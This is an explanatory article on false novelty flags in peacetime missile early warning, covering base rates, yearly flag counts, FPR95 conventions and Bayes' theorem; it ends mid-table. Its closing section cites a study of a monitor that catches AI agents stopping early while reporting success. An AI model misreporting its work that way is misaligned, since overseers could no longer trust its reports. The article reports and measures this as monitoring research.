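# False Novelty Flags in Peacetime Early Warning: Base Rates, Alarm Fatigue and How to Plan for Them

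## What a novelty detector does in a warning system

A novelty detector (an "out-of-distribution detector" in machine-learning research) is software that scores how much a new input differs from a classifier's training data and raises a notice when the score passes a set level. The classifier is a separate program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into kinds, such as "missile" and "forest fire". It returns an answer for every input, even one unlike any of those examples. The detector is meant to catch these unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on the classifier's answer.

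Missile early warning has an obvious use for a novelty detector, but running one there is difficult. Warning systems operate for years in peacetime, when almost everything their sensors pick up is ordinary, and even a good detector flags some ordinary inputs by mistake. These mistakes accumulate, and crews may learn to discount the detector's flags. Anyone who sets up or evaluates such a detector needs to know how many false flags to expect and how to handle them.

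### From sensor to duty crew

The American system is a convenient example because much of its outline is public. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how infrared satellites first detect the heat of a missile's exhaust within minutes of liftoff, while the engines still burn. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile. Staff at ground facilities collect and interpret the data, and command posts such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon monitor the result around the clock.

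*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of how the United States is modernizing its nuclear command system, explains the rule of "dual phenomenology", under which a warning should have support from several independent sources so that a fault or a trick of the light in one of them is not mistaken for an attack. If the data look serious, officers convene a threat conference to assess them. A missile attack conference follows if the signs of a launch grow stronger. An intercontinental attack may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes for this process.

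An infrared sensor responds to heat from any source, so its detections have to be sorted before they reach the crew. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the now-retired Defense Support Program satellites detected missile launches in Iraq in 1991 but also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Hays writes that by the 1970s these satellites used automated recognition of infrared signatures to separate missile plumes from the background, and that early warning radars filtered their cluttered returns automatically because operators could not do so unaided.

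Older software sorted detections automatically using rules that engineers wrote down, while a modern classifier learns its rule from examples. Depending on the system, it may assess single sensor scans, tracks (the paths that software pieces together from successive detections), or whole infrared events from first heat to last. Whatever the detector assesses each time is the decision unit. The choice of unit matters because a sensor produces far more scans than events.

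### What is publicly known about AI in early warning

According to public sources as of late 2026, warning systems rely on old automation and human judgment, and several projects are in development. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current systems as semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret the incoming data. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce the number of false missile tracks. Hays reports that the military is exploring AI to help tell real threats from space debris and solar reflections, and that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms for picking out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings.

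The newest official document is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. It asked companies to propose, by 24 September 2026, prototype AI tools that would fuse satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture of space and missile threats. The request calls for alerts with confidence scores and says existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current". It covers space and missile threats in general rather than nuclear warning in particular. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, an opinion piece from the same month, argues that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, such as intelligence analysis and decision support, while governments have only a limited grasp of the risks.

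None of these accounts describes a novelty detector in use in a nuclear warning system. The closest is a suggestion, relayed by Agahi, that AI could search sensor readings for unusual patterns that point to a broken sensor. This is only weak evidence that no such detector exists. Hays notes that even the Pentagon's rules for certifying nuclear command systems are classified, so an outsider might not hear of one.

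### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

Suppose a classifier has to tell missiles from forest fires by a single measurement, the speed at which the heat source moves, on an invented scale. In the training data, fires sit between 1 and 3 and missiles between 7 and 9. The classifier learns to draw the line at 5, and it turns a speed *v* into a probability with a standard formula:

probability of missile = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v* − 5))

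The formula gives a typical fire at 2 a missile probability of about 5% and a typical missile at 8 about 95%. Both are sensible. If a dead satellite then falls back into the atmosphere and crosses the sensor's view at 15, far faster than anything in the training data, the formula returns 99.995%. The classifier is more confident that the satellite is a missile than it is about a typical real missile, because its confidence depends only on how far the input lies from the dividing line, not on whether the training data included anything similar.

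Real classifiers use many measurements and far more complicated formulas, and they don't fail on every strange input, but the weakness is well known. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) lists excessive confidence in wrong answers among the standing problems of deep neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern image recognition. A classifier could also make the opposite error and label a missile with an unusual flight profile as a fire. In either case, a crew that sees only the label and the classifier's confidence can't tell that the label is unreliable.

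### A score, a threshold and a flag

A novelty detector supplies the missing hint by measuring how close the same input is to the training data. One of the simplest scores is the average distance to the nearest training examples, say the nearest three. For example, we can compare new events with four of the training missiles, whose speeds are 7.1, 7.8, 8.3 and 9.0. A new event at 8.0 lies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 away from its three nearest neighbors, so its score is about 0.5. The falling satellite at 15 lies 6.0, 6.7 and 7.2 away from its nearest three, so its score is about 6.6. When each event has more measurements, the detector puts them on a common scale and computes the distance across all of them at once.

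The detector raises a flag when an input's score exceeds a threshold. A common way to choose the threshold is to run the detector on many familiar inputs, the kind the classifier was trained on, and pick the score that only a small share of them exceed. If that share is 1% and the matching score is 1.5, the detector flags the satellite as novel but not the event at 8.0.

Engineers who choose this way decide in advance that 1% of familiar inputs will trigger a flag. A detector that produces false flags at that rate is working as designed and doesn't need repair.

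Dario and colleagues built a similarly simple detector for a program that finds runways in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. It measures four properties of each picture: brightness, color saturation, entropy (roughly, how irregular the picture is) and the amount of edges. It learns the normal range of each property from the training pictures, excluding a small share of extreme values, such as 1%, and flags any picture that falls outside at least one range. Because one is enough, four independent checks that each flag 1% of familiar pictures would together flag 1 − 0.99⁴, or nearly 4%.

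A detector like this is good at noticing when familiar things appear under changed conditions, such as a runway in fog or any scene through a noisy camera. It is much less suited to noticing a new kind of thing in a picture of ordinary brightness. Dario and colleagues call the changed conditions covariate shift and the new content semantic shift, and they consider semantic shift harder to detect because the detector has to interpret what is in the data. A warning system is likely to encounter both, for example covariate shift from an aging sensor and semantic shift from a new rocket.

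### What a flag can mean

A flag means that the input scored as unlike the training data. It does not mean that an attack is under way. It doesn't even mean that the classifier has made a mistake. Behind the same notice on the same screen there may be any of the following:

- **A false novelty flag.** The input was familiar after all. It was, say, an ordinary forest fire that happened to burn a little hotter or move a little faster than nearly all the fires in the training data.
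- **A harmless novelty.** The input really is unfamiliar, but it is no threat and the classifier handles it correctly. A company might fly a new commercial rocket whose plume matches nothing in the training data, and the classifier might still label it a space launch.
- **An input that misleads the classifier.** The input is unfamiliar and the label is wrong, as when the classifier calls the falling satellite a missile, or calls a new missile a fire. This is the case for which engineers install the detector.

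(A new type of missile that the classifier correctly labels a missile fits none of the three. There the crew already has an alarm, and the flag is a reason to check it against other sensors.)

Harmless novelties are fairly common, and Dario and colleagues call it generalisation when a model gets an unfamiliar input right. They also note that a model can get familiar inputs wrong. A novelty detector will flag these only by luck, because nothing about them is novel. They cite earlier work which concluded that detecting unfamiliar data is at best a rough proxy for detecting a model's errors.

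A flag affects how far a crew should trust the classifier's label. When the label is "missile", a flag is a reason to examine the radar data more closely before accepting the label. Counting the flag as a second, independent sign of attack would be a serious mistake, because the detector and the classifier use the same input. Treating the flag as proof that the alarm is false would be just as serious a mistake.

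### Four rates from one table

Four numbers describe how a detector performs, and people mix them up constantly. Take an invented system that judges 10,000 infrared events in a year, of which 10 really are unfamiliar. Suppose its detector does well and produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar events | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Familiar events | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
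| All events | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar, here 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%. The false-flag rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags, 100 out of 9,990, or about 1%. The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it flags, 9 out of 10, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are unfamiliar, 9 out of 109, or about 8%.

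A 1% false-flag rate means that the detector flags 1% of familiar events as novel. People often misread it as meaning that 1% of the flags are false, but in the table 92% are. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be low even with a low false-flag rate when nearly all events are familiar.

Precision can also overstate how often flags identify wrong labels. It counts a flag on a new commercial rocket as correct because the rocket was unfamiliar, even if it was harmless. If 8 of the 9 correct flags in the table were harmless novelties, precision would still be 8%, but only one of the 109 flags would have pointed to a wrong label.

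### Why peacetime makes it harder

In peacetime, the familiar row of the table keeps growing while the unfamiliar row hardly changes. Engineers have plenty of ordinary data, so they can measure the false-flag rate closely. They have much less data for measuring the detection rate, because the inputs they most want to catch have seldom or never occurred. No country has launched a nuclear attack by missile, so a classifier has to learn what one looks like from test flights, space launches, conventional missile attacks and simulations. A real attack might differ from all of these, especially if it used new weapons. Cortino and Murphy single out hypersonic missiles as a new difficulty for the sensors.

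Engineers can make up for the shortage of real novel examples by creating artificial ones, as Dario and colleagues did when they added fog, blur, noise and other distortions to their test pictures at three levels of severity. A detection rate measured this way applies to the distortions tested, and may be a poor guide to how often the detector would flag a weapon that nobody has seen in flight.

The crew has a similar shortage. In the invented system, the crew sees 109 flags in a year on duty, and quite possibly all of them are false or harmless. An operator could serve a full tour without seeing a flag that mattered, and that kind of experience teaches people to answer alarms slowly or not at all.

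## How many false flags to expect in a year

The expected number of false flags in a year is the number of familiar inputs that year multiplied by the false-flag rate. In the invented system with 10,000 infrared events, 10 of them unfamiliar, a 1% rate gives 9,990 × 0.01, or about 100 false flags. Most mistakes happen in deciding what counts as one input and which published number is the false-flag rate.

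### Choosing what to count

According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared System* fact sheet, the sensors on these American satellites send raw data to the ground and also process signals on board and transmit the events they detect. A detector could therefore assess either scans from the raw data or events from the processed data.

CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a reference page from a Washington think tank, reports that the satellites image the whole surface of the Earth every ten seconds. At one decision per scan, the scan-level version of the invented system makes 8,640 decisions a day, or 3,153,600 a year. That is about 315 times as many as the event-level version makes, although both cover the whole Earth.

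The unit can be smaller than a scan. If the software cuts each image into 1,000 tiles and scores each tile separately, it makes more than three billion decisions a year.

A warning system has to assess a launch before the missile's engines burn out, so its software would probably rescore the event with each new scan. A rocket that burns for five minutes would then receive 30 scores. If every score had an independent 1% chance of passing the threshold, the share of familiar events with at least one flag would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. If all events lasted five minutes, that would mean about 2,600 flagged events a year instead of 100. Successive scores of the same event tend to be similar, so the real figure would lie between 100 and 2,600. Anyone who quotes a 1% rate for such a detector has to specify whether it means 1% of scores or 1% of events.

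Engineers also cannot measure a rate on one unit and assume that it holds for another. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested drift detectors, which are closely related to novelty detectors but compare a whole batch of inputs with reference data instead of judging inputs one by one. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring and drew every daily batch from the reference data itself, so every alarm was false. One widely used method, the population stability index, compares histograms of the two sets of data. At the same alarm threshold, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records in each batch, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150, and on fewer than 2 with 200. Another method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, averaged less than half a day of alarms at every batch size. Singh used census records, so the numbers are weak evidence about infrared data, but they show how much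 the choice of unit alone can change the alarm count.

### How many events there are

The best public figure for a year of infrared events dates from about September 2016. Col. Kerri Mellor, an Air Force division chief, said in a talk reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine that the satellites picked up more than 300 missile events and more than 10,000 "events of interest" in a typical year. The invented system's 10,000 events are based on this figure. CSIS gives similar figures of 8,000 infrared events in 2014 and over 7,000 between January and August 2015.

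Lt. Gen. David Miller gave a more recent but vaguer count at a change-of-command ceremony in July 2025. He said that the Space Force's missile warning unit had tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in the previous two years (Grim, *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*). That is at least 10,000 infrared events a year, and could be several times that.

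All these figures count what remained after some sorting. None of the sources gives the number of heat detections before software and analysts picked out the events of interest, and a detector placed ahead of that sorting would judge more inputs. (Yearly counts of the threat conferences at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, measure something much further downstream.)

The number of missile launches also varies widely from year to year. Everstine, in *Spacecom*, reports that the American military tracked more than 11,000 missile launches in a little over a year after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. According to slides by Col. Robert Davis, *Space Sensing Update* (Davis, 2023), worldwide missile launches in 2022 were at 1,200% of previous yearly averages. The two figures are hard to reconcile with Mellor's 300, since 11,000 is more than 30 times as many, and the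 sources may well count different things. Everstine quotes General James Dickinson referring to "indications and warnings" of launches, and one launch might produce more than one.

The uncertainty is tolerable for estimating the flag count. If missile events rise twelvefold, from 300 to 3,600, and everything else stays the same, total events rise from 10,000 to 13,300 and false flags at 1% rise from 100 to about 133. If missile events rise to 9,400 a year, roughly the rate that Everstine's figure implies, false flags reach about 190. Both estimates hold only if the extra launches look like those in the training data. A war fought with new or modified missiles would raise both the number of flagged events and their share of the total.

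### The yearly total

The table shows the expected number of false flags in a year for both versions of the invented system, at several false-flag rates. The average wait between flags is the length of the year divided by the number of flags. The scan columns are calculated as if every scan were familiar, because the few unfamiliar ones would hardly change the totals.

| False-flag rate | Event level: false flags a year | Average wait | Scan level: false flags a year | Average wait |
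|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 18 hours | 157,680 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 1% | 100 | 3.7 days | 31,536 | 17 minutes |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 weeks | 3,154 | 2.8 hours |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 year | 315 | 28 hours |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 10 years | 32 | 12 days |

A false-flag rate of 1% is bearable at the event level but far too high at the scan level, where a crew would receive 43 false flags in a 12-hour shift. To reduce scan-level false flags to 100 a year, engineers would need a rate of about 1 in 31,500 scans.

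Buyers can also use the table to check a supplier's claim. "99.9% specificity" (a 0.1% false-flag rate) could mean 10 false flags a year or more than 3,000, depending on the unit, so a claim that leaves out the unit is useless for planning.

### What "FPR95" means

Engineers who look up a detector's false-flag rate in the research literature will usually find the "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate" (FPR95), which, despite its name, is often not the rate they need.

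The term "false-positive rate" is ambiguous because researchers disagree about which class to call positive. Some call the unfamiliar inputs positive, as an alarm designer would. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) does this, so its true-positive rate is the detection rate and its false-positive rate is the false-flag rate. Others call the familiar inputs positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defined FPR95 this way, as the chance that the detector takes an unfamiliar image for a familiar one when it correctly accepts 95% of the familiar ones. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses almost the same wording.

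Suppose that a paper reports an FPR95 of 20%, and that the detector performs just as well on the 10,000 events of the invented system. The two conventions lead to very different years:

| | Unfamiliar inputs are "positive" | Familiar inputs are "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| How the tester sets the threshold | The detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs | The detector leaves 95% of familiar inputs unflagged |
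| What FPR95 measures | Share of familiar inputs flagged | Share of unfamiliar inputs missed |
| False-flag rate | 20% | 5% |
| False flags a year | 1,998 | 500 |
| Unfamiliar events missed, out of 10 | 0.5 on average | 2 on average |

Under the second convention, the false-flag rate is 5% whatever the FPR95 is. A detector with an FPR95 of 2% and one with an FPR95 of 40% both raise 500 false flags a year at the event level and 157,680 at the scan level. The first detector misses far fewer unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't reduce the crew's workload unless the engineers also move the threshold.

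Readers can't always tell which convention a paper follows. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) traced the measure through earlier work and found papers that cite one another but switch between the two meanings without saying so. A survey of the field, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar inputs mistaken for familiar ones, then says that it shows a model's "propensity for false alarms". For a crew waiting for novelty flags, such a mistake is a missed novelty, not a false alarm. The safest check is to find how the researchers set the threshold. If they set it so that 95% of familiar data passes, the false-flag rate is 5%.

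The 95% is a convention for comparing detectors on equal terms, and working systems don't have to use it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), which sets its threshold on familiar data, recommends FPR95 for safety-critical uses because it shows the risk of accepting unfamiliar inputs. That is a fair reason to consider FPR95 when choosing between detectors, but an engineer who copies the benchmark threshold into a working system is also choosing to flag one familiar input in twenty.

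### From the benchmark to service

Both error rates may get worse when a detector is used outside the benchmark. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examined detectors whose thresholds were set using the familiar data from training. On new samples of familiar data, these detectors flagged on average 1.94 times as much as planned. The spread of the familiar data had changed between training and testing, and correcting for a shift in its average did not help.

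If the same factor applied to the invented system, a planned 1% would become 1.94%, and the crew would see 194 false flags a year instead of 100. At the scan level, a planned 5% would produce about 306,000 false flags a year. The factor comes from benchmark data and could be larger or smaller for an infrared sensor, but it is still a good reason to treat the table above as provisional and keep some spare capacity until the first months of operation confirm it.

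Miss rates can worsen even more in deployment. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compared the miss rates that benchmarks report for certain detectors with the same detectors' miss rates in deployment. One detector reportedly missed 4.98% of the unfamiliar pictures in a test based on ImageNet, a large image collection, but would miss 35.32% in deployment. On CIFAR-100, a smaller collection, the figures were 26.20% and 79.84%. The paper attributes the inflated benchmark results to detectors that had learned to recognize particular datasets rather than novelty. With the ImageNet figures, the invented system would go from missing one unfamiliar event every two years to missing three or four every year. These misses don't add to the false-flag count, but a buyer might accept many false flags in return for a detection rate that the system achieves only on the benchmark.

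### The chance of a flag on one shift

We need the Poisson distribution to work out from a yearly total how many false flags a shift leader should expect on a given night. It is the standard description of how many rare events occur in a fixed period when they happen independently and at a steady rate.

It follows from a simple calculation. If each of *n* familiar inputs has a chance *f* of raising a flag, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *f* is small, this is very nearly e^−*nf*. The product *nf* is just the expected number of flags in the period, usually written λ, so

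chance of at least one flag = 1 − e^−λ

chance of exactly *k* flags = λ^*k* · e^−λ / *k*!

Here *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. A year has 730 shifts of 12 hours, so for the event-level system with 100 false flags a year, λ for one shift is 100/730, or 0.137. The chance of at least one false flag on a shift is 1 − e^−0.137, about 13%, or roughly one shift in eight. An operator who works a quarter of the shifts will see about 25 false flags a year.

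The waiting time follows from the same reasoning. If false flags arrive at a rate of *r* a day, then

chance of waiting longer than *t* days = e^−*rt*

With 100 false flags a year, *r* is 0.274 and the average wait is 3.65 days, but the waits vary widely. Half are shorter than two and a half days, and about 24 of the 100 flags arrive within a day of the one before. About two waits a year last longer than two weeks. Chance alone can therefore produce two quiet weeks when the detector is working, or two flags on the same day when nothing unusual is going on.

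A 1% false-flag rate per scan produces 43 false flags on an average shift. By the formula, the chance of a shift with none is e^−43, effectively zero.

### Adding sensors and detectors

The expected number of false flags is the sum of the expected numbers from each detector. If three detectors each judge the same 9,990 familiar events in a year at a 1% false-flag rate, the expected total is about 300, whether or not the detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

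The number of events the crew must investigate depends on how often the detectors flag the same ones. If all three always flag the same events, the 300 flags concern only 100 events. If their errors are independent, at least one detector flags 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, of the events, which is 297. Detectors that read the same data will probably fall somewhere in between. An operations room that shows each detector's flag separately can easily give the crew three notices for a single event.

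A second detector is useful because its errors are independent of the first's, even though that independence looks like a disadvantage when counting false flags. If the two always gave the same result, the second would add only another notice.

The number of sensors is growing. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Space Systems Command awards nine launches to strengthen U.S. missile warning*, two launch orders cover 36 new tracking satellites, 18 from L3Harris and 18 from Lockheed Martin. If each satellite had its own scan-level detector, judged one scan every ten seconds and had a false-flag rate of 0.1%, the group would raise about 113,500 false flags a year. The ten-second interval is an assumption carried over from the older satellites. To keep the whole group within a flag budget written for one satellite, each satellite would be allowed 1/36 of that budget.

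Davis's slides show that buyers of these systems see a related problem. The slides list displaying notifications to users as a task for industry and describe the difficulty as "limited operators, increased detections".

### Why flags come in bunches

The Poisson formulas assume that flags are independent, which an operator can check against the log. With 100 independent flags a year, the operator should expect about 11 days a year with two or more flags, about one day a year with three or more, and about one day in 14 years with four or more. If the log contains several days with four or more, the flags are not independent or their rate is not steady.

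The most obvious reason to expect such days is that successive scans often show the same events. A fire that burns for an hour appears in 360 scans. If it is slightly hotter than nearly all the fires in the training data, it may pass the threshold in most of them. The 31,536 yearly flags of the scan-level system at 1% could come from 88 such fires. The expected total would still be right, but the crew would see 88 long bursts separated by days of silence instead of one flag every 17 minutes.

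Software can combine a burst into a single notice. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detectors that monitor a simulated lunar lander, merges each unbroken run of scores above the threshold into one detection. This works well for a steady fire, but a fire whose score hovers around the threshold produces many short runs, each counted as a new detection.

Real events can also arrive together. The invented system averages 27 events a day. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) describes a missile warning officer who helped respond to more than 150 missiles launched toward Israel within hours in April 2024, and who helped lead a crew that tracked nearly 200 that October. If errors were independent at 1%, 200 extra familiar events would add only about two false flags. But missiles in a barrage may be of the same few types, fired from the same few areas. If one scores just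 above the threshold, many of the others probably will too, and the crew could receive dozens of false flags when it is busiest.

The rate of false flags varies with season and weather. Forest fires are more common in dry months, and cloud and the angle of the sun change what an infrared sensor detects. Suppose 60 of the year's 100 false flags fall within three dry months and the other 40 are spread over the remaining nine. Even if the flags are otherwise independent, a day with four or more would come about once every 2.3 years, instead of once every 14 years at a constant rate.

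Mittag and colleagues found a small-scale example of ordinary data whose scores change with time. One of their detectors gave different scores in the early and late parts of normal flights. Because the disturbances always came late, the detector seemed good at telling disturbed flights from normal ones. When the researchers compared disturbed and normal flights at the same moments, it scored 0.539 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector for infrared data could also respond to the time of day or the month, so its false flags would gather at particular hours or seasons.

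The largest bursts are likely to follow a change in the equipment. Suppose engineers have held a scan-level system to 100 false flags a year. A sensor recalibration then makes all images slightly brighter, and the share of flagged scans rises to 1%. A 12-hour shift has 4,320 scans, so the next crew receives about 43 flags. If nobody adjusts the detector for a month, the total reaches about 2,600, or 26 years' worth at the planned rate.

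Changes like this are a normal part of running a warning system:

- **Old sensors leave.** As Albon reports, the Space Force retired its last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026. Mellor's yearly count from 2016 had included detections by these older satellites, so a detector trained on data from that period would have learned a mixture of sensors that no longer exists.
- **New sensors arrive.** GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites*, a report from the auditing office of the US Congress, shows a plan to replenish the tracking satellites in low orbit every two years.
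- **Software changes on the ground.** In September 2025 a warning squadron accepted new software for processing satellite data, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*. DefenseScoop reports that the office responsible expects to deliver new capabilities for the same ground system every year.

A software update can give an event-level detector different measurements of the same fire even when no sensor has changed. The new program may draw the event's boundaries or estimate its brightness differently.

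Some of the flags after such a change are not strictly false. A fire seen through a brighter sensor does differ from the training data. If the classifier still labels it correctly, the flag marks a harmless novelty, but the crew still has to deal with it. Whoever keeps the log should decide in advance how to record these flags, because otherwise the measured false-flag rate will depend on who filled in the form.

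### Reporting the spread as well as the average

An average of 100 flags a year can be spread over many shifts or bunched into a few. The variance-to-mean ratio measures this bunching. It is the variance of the number of flags per shift (the average squared distance of the counts from their mean) divided by the mean. If flags are independent and arrive at a steady rate, the ratio is close to 1, because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. A ratio well above 1 means that the flags come in bunches.

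The next table compares three invented years, each with 100 flags in 730 shifts. In the first, the flags are independent. In the second, 60 of them fall in the three dry months. In the third, a sensor change causes 43 flags on one shift, and the other 57 are scattered through the year.

| Year | Ratio, counted by shift | Ratio, counted by month | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent flags | about 1 | about 1 | usually 2 |
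| Dry season | 1.09 | 6.4 | 2 or 3 |
| One sensor change | 19 | 18 | 43 |

The dry season is obvious in monthly counts but barely shows in counts by shift. With 730 shifts, the ratio varies by about 0.05 from chance alone, so a value of 1.09 is easy to overlook. Computing the ratio both by shift and by month is therefore worthwhile.

The ratio still doesn't tell a planner how many people to have on duty. In the third year, the average shift has 0.14 flags, which any crew could handle, but the crew on the worst shift gets one every 17 minutes for 12 hours and might have to check the radar data for each. Whoever accepts a detector for service should ask how many flags came on the worst shift of the trial, as well as for the average and the ratio. They should also ask whether the trial included a sensor or software change. A trial without such a change may show a ratio near 1 and a worst shift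 of two flags, which would be a poor guide to the week after the next update.

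## What a single flag tells the crew

A flag raises the probability that an event is unfamiliar. The new probability depends on the detection rate, the false-flag rate and the base rate, and people tend to forget the base rate.

### From counts to a formula

The invented system, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-flag rate of 1%, has a precision of 9 in 109, or about 8%. To do the same sum for any system, write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-flag rate:

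precision = *b* · *d* / (*b* · *d* + (1 − *b*) · *f*)

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The numerator is the share of all events that are both unfamiliar and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all events that are flagged.

The theorem is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × *d* / *f*

The likelihood ratio, *d*/*f*, is how many times more likely the detector is to flag an unfamiliar event than a familiar one. Here it is 0.9/0.01, or 90. Before the flag, the odds that an event is unfamiliar are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 90 gives the odds after the flag, which are 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. The flag is strong evidence, but unfamiliar events are so rare that a flagged event is still probably familiar.

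The next table shows the precision for a detection rate of 90%.

| Unfamiliar events per 10,000 | False-flag rate 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 10 | 2% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

If unfamiliar events become ten times rarer, engineers have to cut the false-flag rate about tenfold to keep the same precision. As a rule of thumb, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only when the false-flag rate is below the base rate times the detection rate. For the invented system, that product is 0.09%.

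This problem is hard to see in laboratory tests because a much larger share of their inputs is unfamiliar. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) describes the traditional test as drawing familiar and unfamiliar inputs with equal probability. On such a test, the hypothetical detector would have a precision of 99%.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured the effect on real data. Its detector looked for jumps in the price of stock-index futures that might mark an economic announcement, and official calendars showed which detections were real. The detector's precision, the share of its detections that were real, was 100% on the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, when every time window contained an announcement. It was 91% on first Fridays of the month, when 82% of windows contained one, and 18% on a wider set of business days, when only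 10.5% did. Averaging the first two results would have given an estimate of about 95% for the third, whereas Bayes' theorem predicted 17.7%.

The detector was accepting about 36% of windows in which nothing had happened. Testing on the Federal Reserve dates could not show this because they included no such windows. A supplier who demonstrates a novelty detector only on interesting launches will miss the same kind of error.

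### What the absence of a flag is worth

In the invented system, 9,891 events a year pass without a flag, and one of them is unfamiliar. If an event isn't flagged, the chance that it is unfamiliar therefore falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900.

An unflagged event is familiar 99.99% of the time, but a detector that never raised a flag would be right almost as often, because 99.9% of all events are familiar. A better measure is the likelihood ratio for no flag, (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), which here is about 0.1. If the detector catches only 20% of some new kind of missile, the ratio for that kind is 0.81, and the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that no such missile is present.

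Silence is most informative when a signal was expected. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) applied a Bayesian warning model to the weeks before Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misinterpreted. The invented detector raises about nine flags a month. If the flags are independent, the chance of a month with none is about 1 in 9,000, so a crew that gets no flags for a month should suspect that the detector has stopped working.

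### Axelsson's argument

The best-known statement of the base-rate problem for alarms comes from computer security, where intrusion detection systems search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and one security officer who has other duties. Its computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects about ten records. If the system checks records in groups of ten, it checks 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

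| False-alarm rate per event | Detection rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 2 | 1 | about 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 1.4 | 1 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2 | 100 | 2% |

The detection rate hardly matters here. Raising it from 70% to 100% adds only 0.6 real alarms a day. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 adds 99 false alarms a day, because it applies to the 99,998 harmless events. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits how useful such a system can be, and that it has to be around 1 in 100,000 or lower.

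A longer version from 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compared this requirement with published test results. Some systems that searched for known attack patterns came close to meeting it. The anomaly detectors, which flag anything unusual and so most resemble novelty detectors, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. With several of the tested systems, between one in ten and one in a thousand of the officer's alarms would have been real.

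The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion also depends on how people behave. One false alarm a day is easy to investigate, and even 100 might be manageable with enough staff. Axelsson believed that an officer whose alarms were mostly false would learn to ignore them all, but acknowledged that nobody had yet tested this in computer security. Experiments can test whether people discount alarms in line with their precision.

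Unfamiliar events are 50 times more common in the invented warning system than intrusions are at Axelsson's site, so its false-flag rate can be higher. For two in three flags to be correct, that rate would need to be about 1 in 2,200 events.

### The same arithmetic in a 2026 monitor

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found the same pattern in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using other software. These agents sometimes stop before a task is done and report back as if nothing were wrong. The study's monitor scores how far each run lies from a reference set of successful runs. It works much like a novelty detector, and its threshold also comes from familiar data alone.

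On the test data, the monitor's precision was about 98%. But 144 of the 165 test runs were failures, a share that the paper says no real deployment would match. Naagarajan and Streif used Bayes' theorem to work out the precision at more realistic failure rates:

| False-positive rate | Share of failures caught | Precision if 5% of runs fail | Precision if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
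| 5% | 58% | 0.38 | 0.10 |

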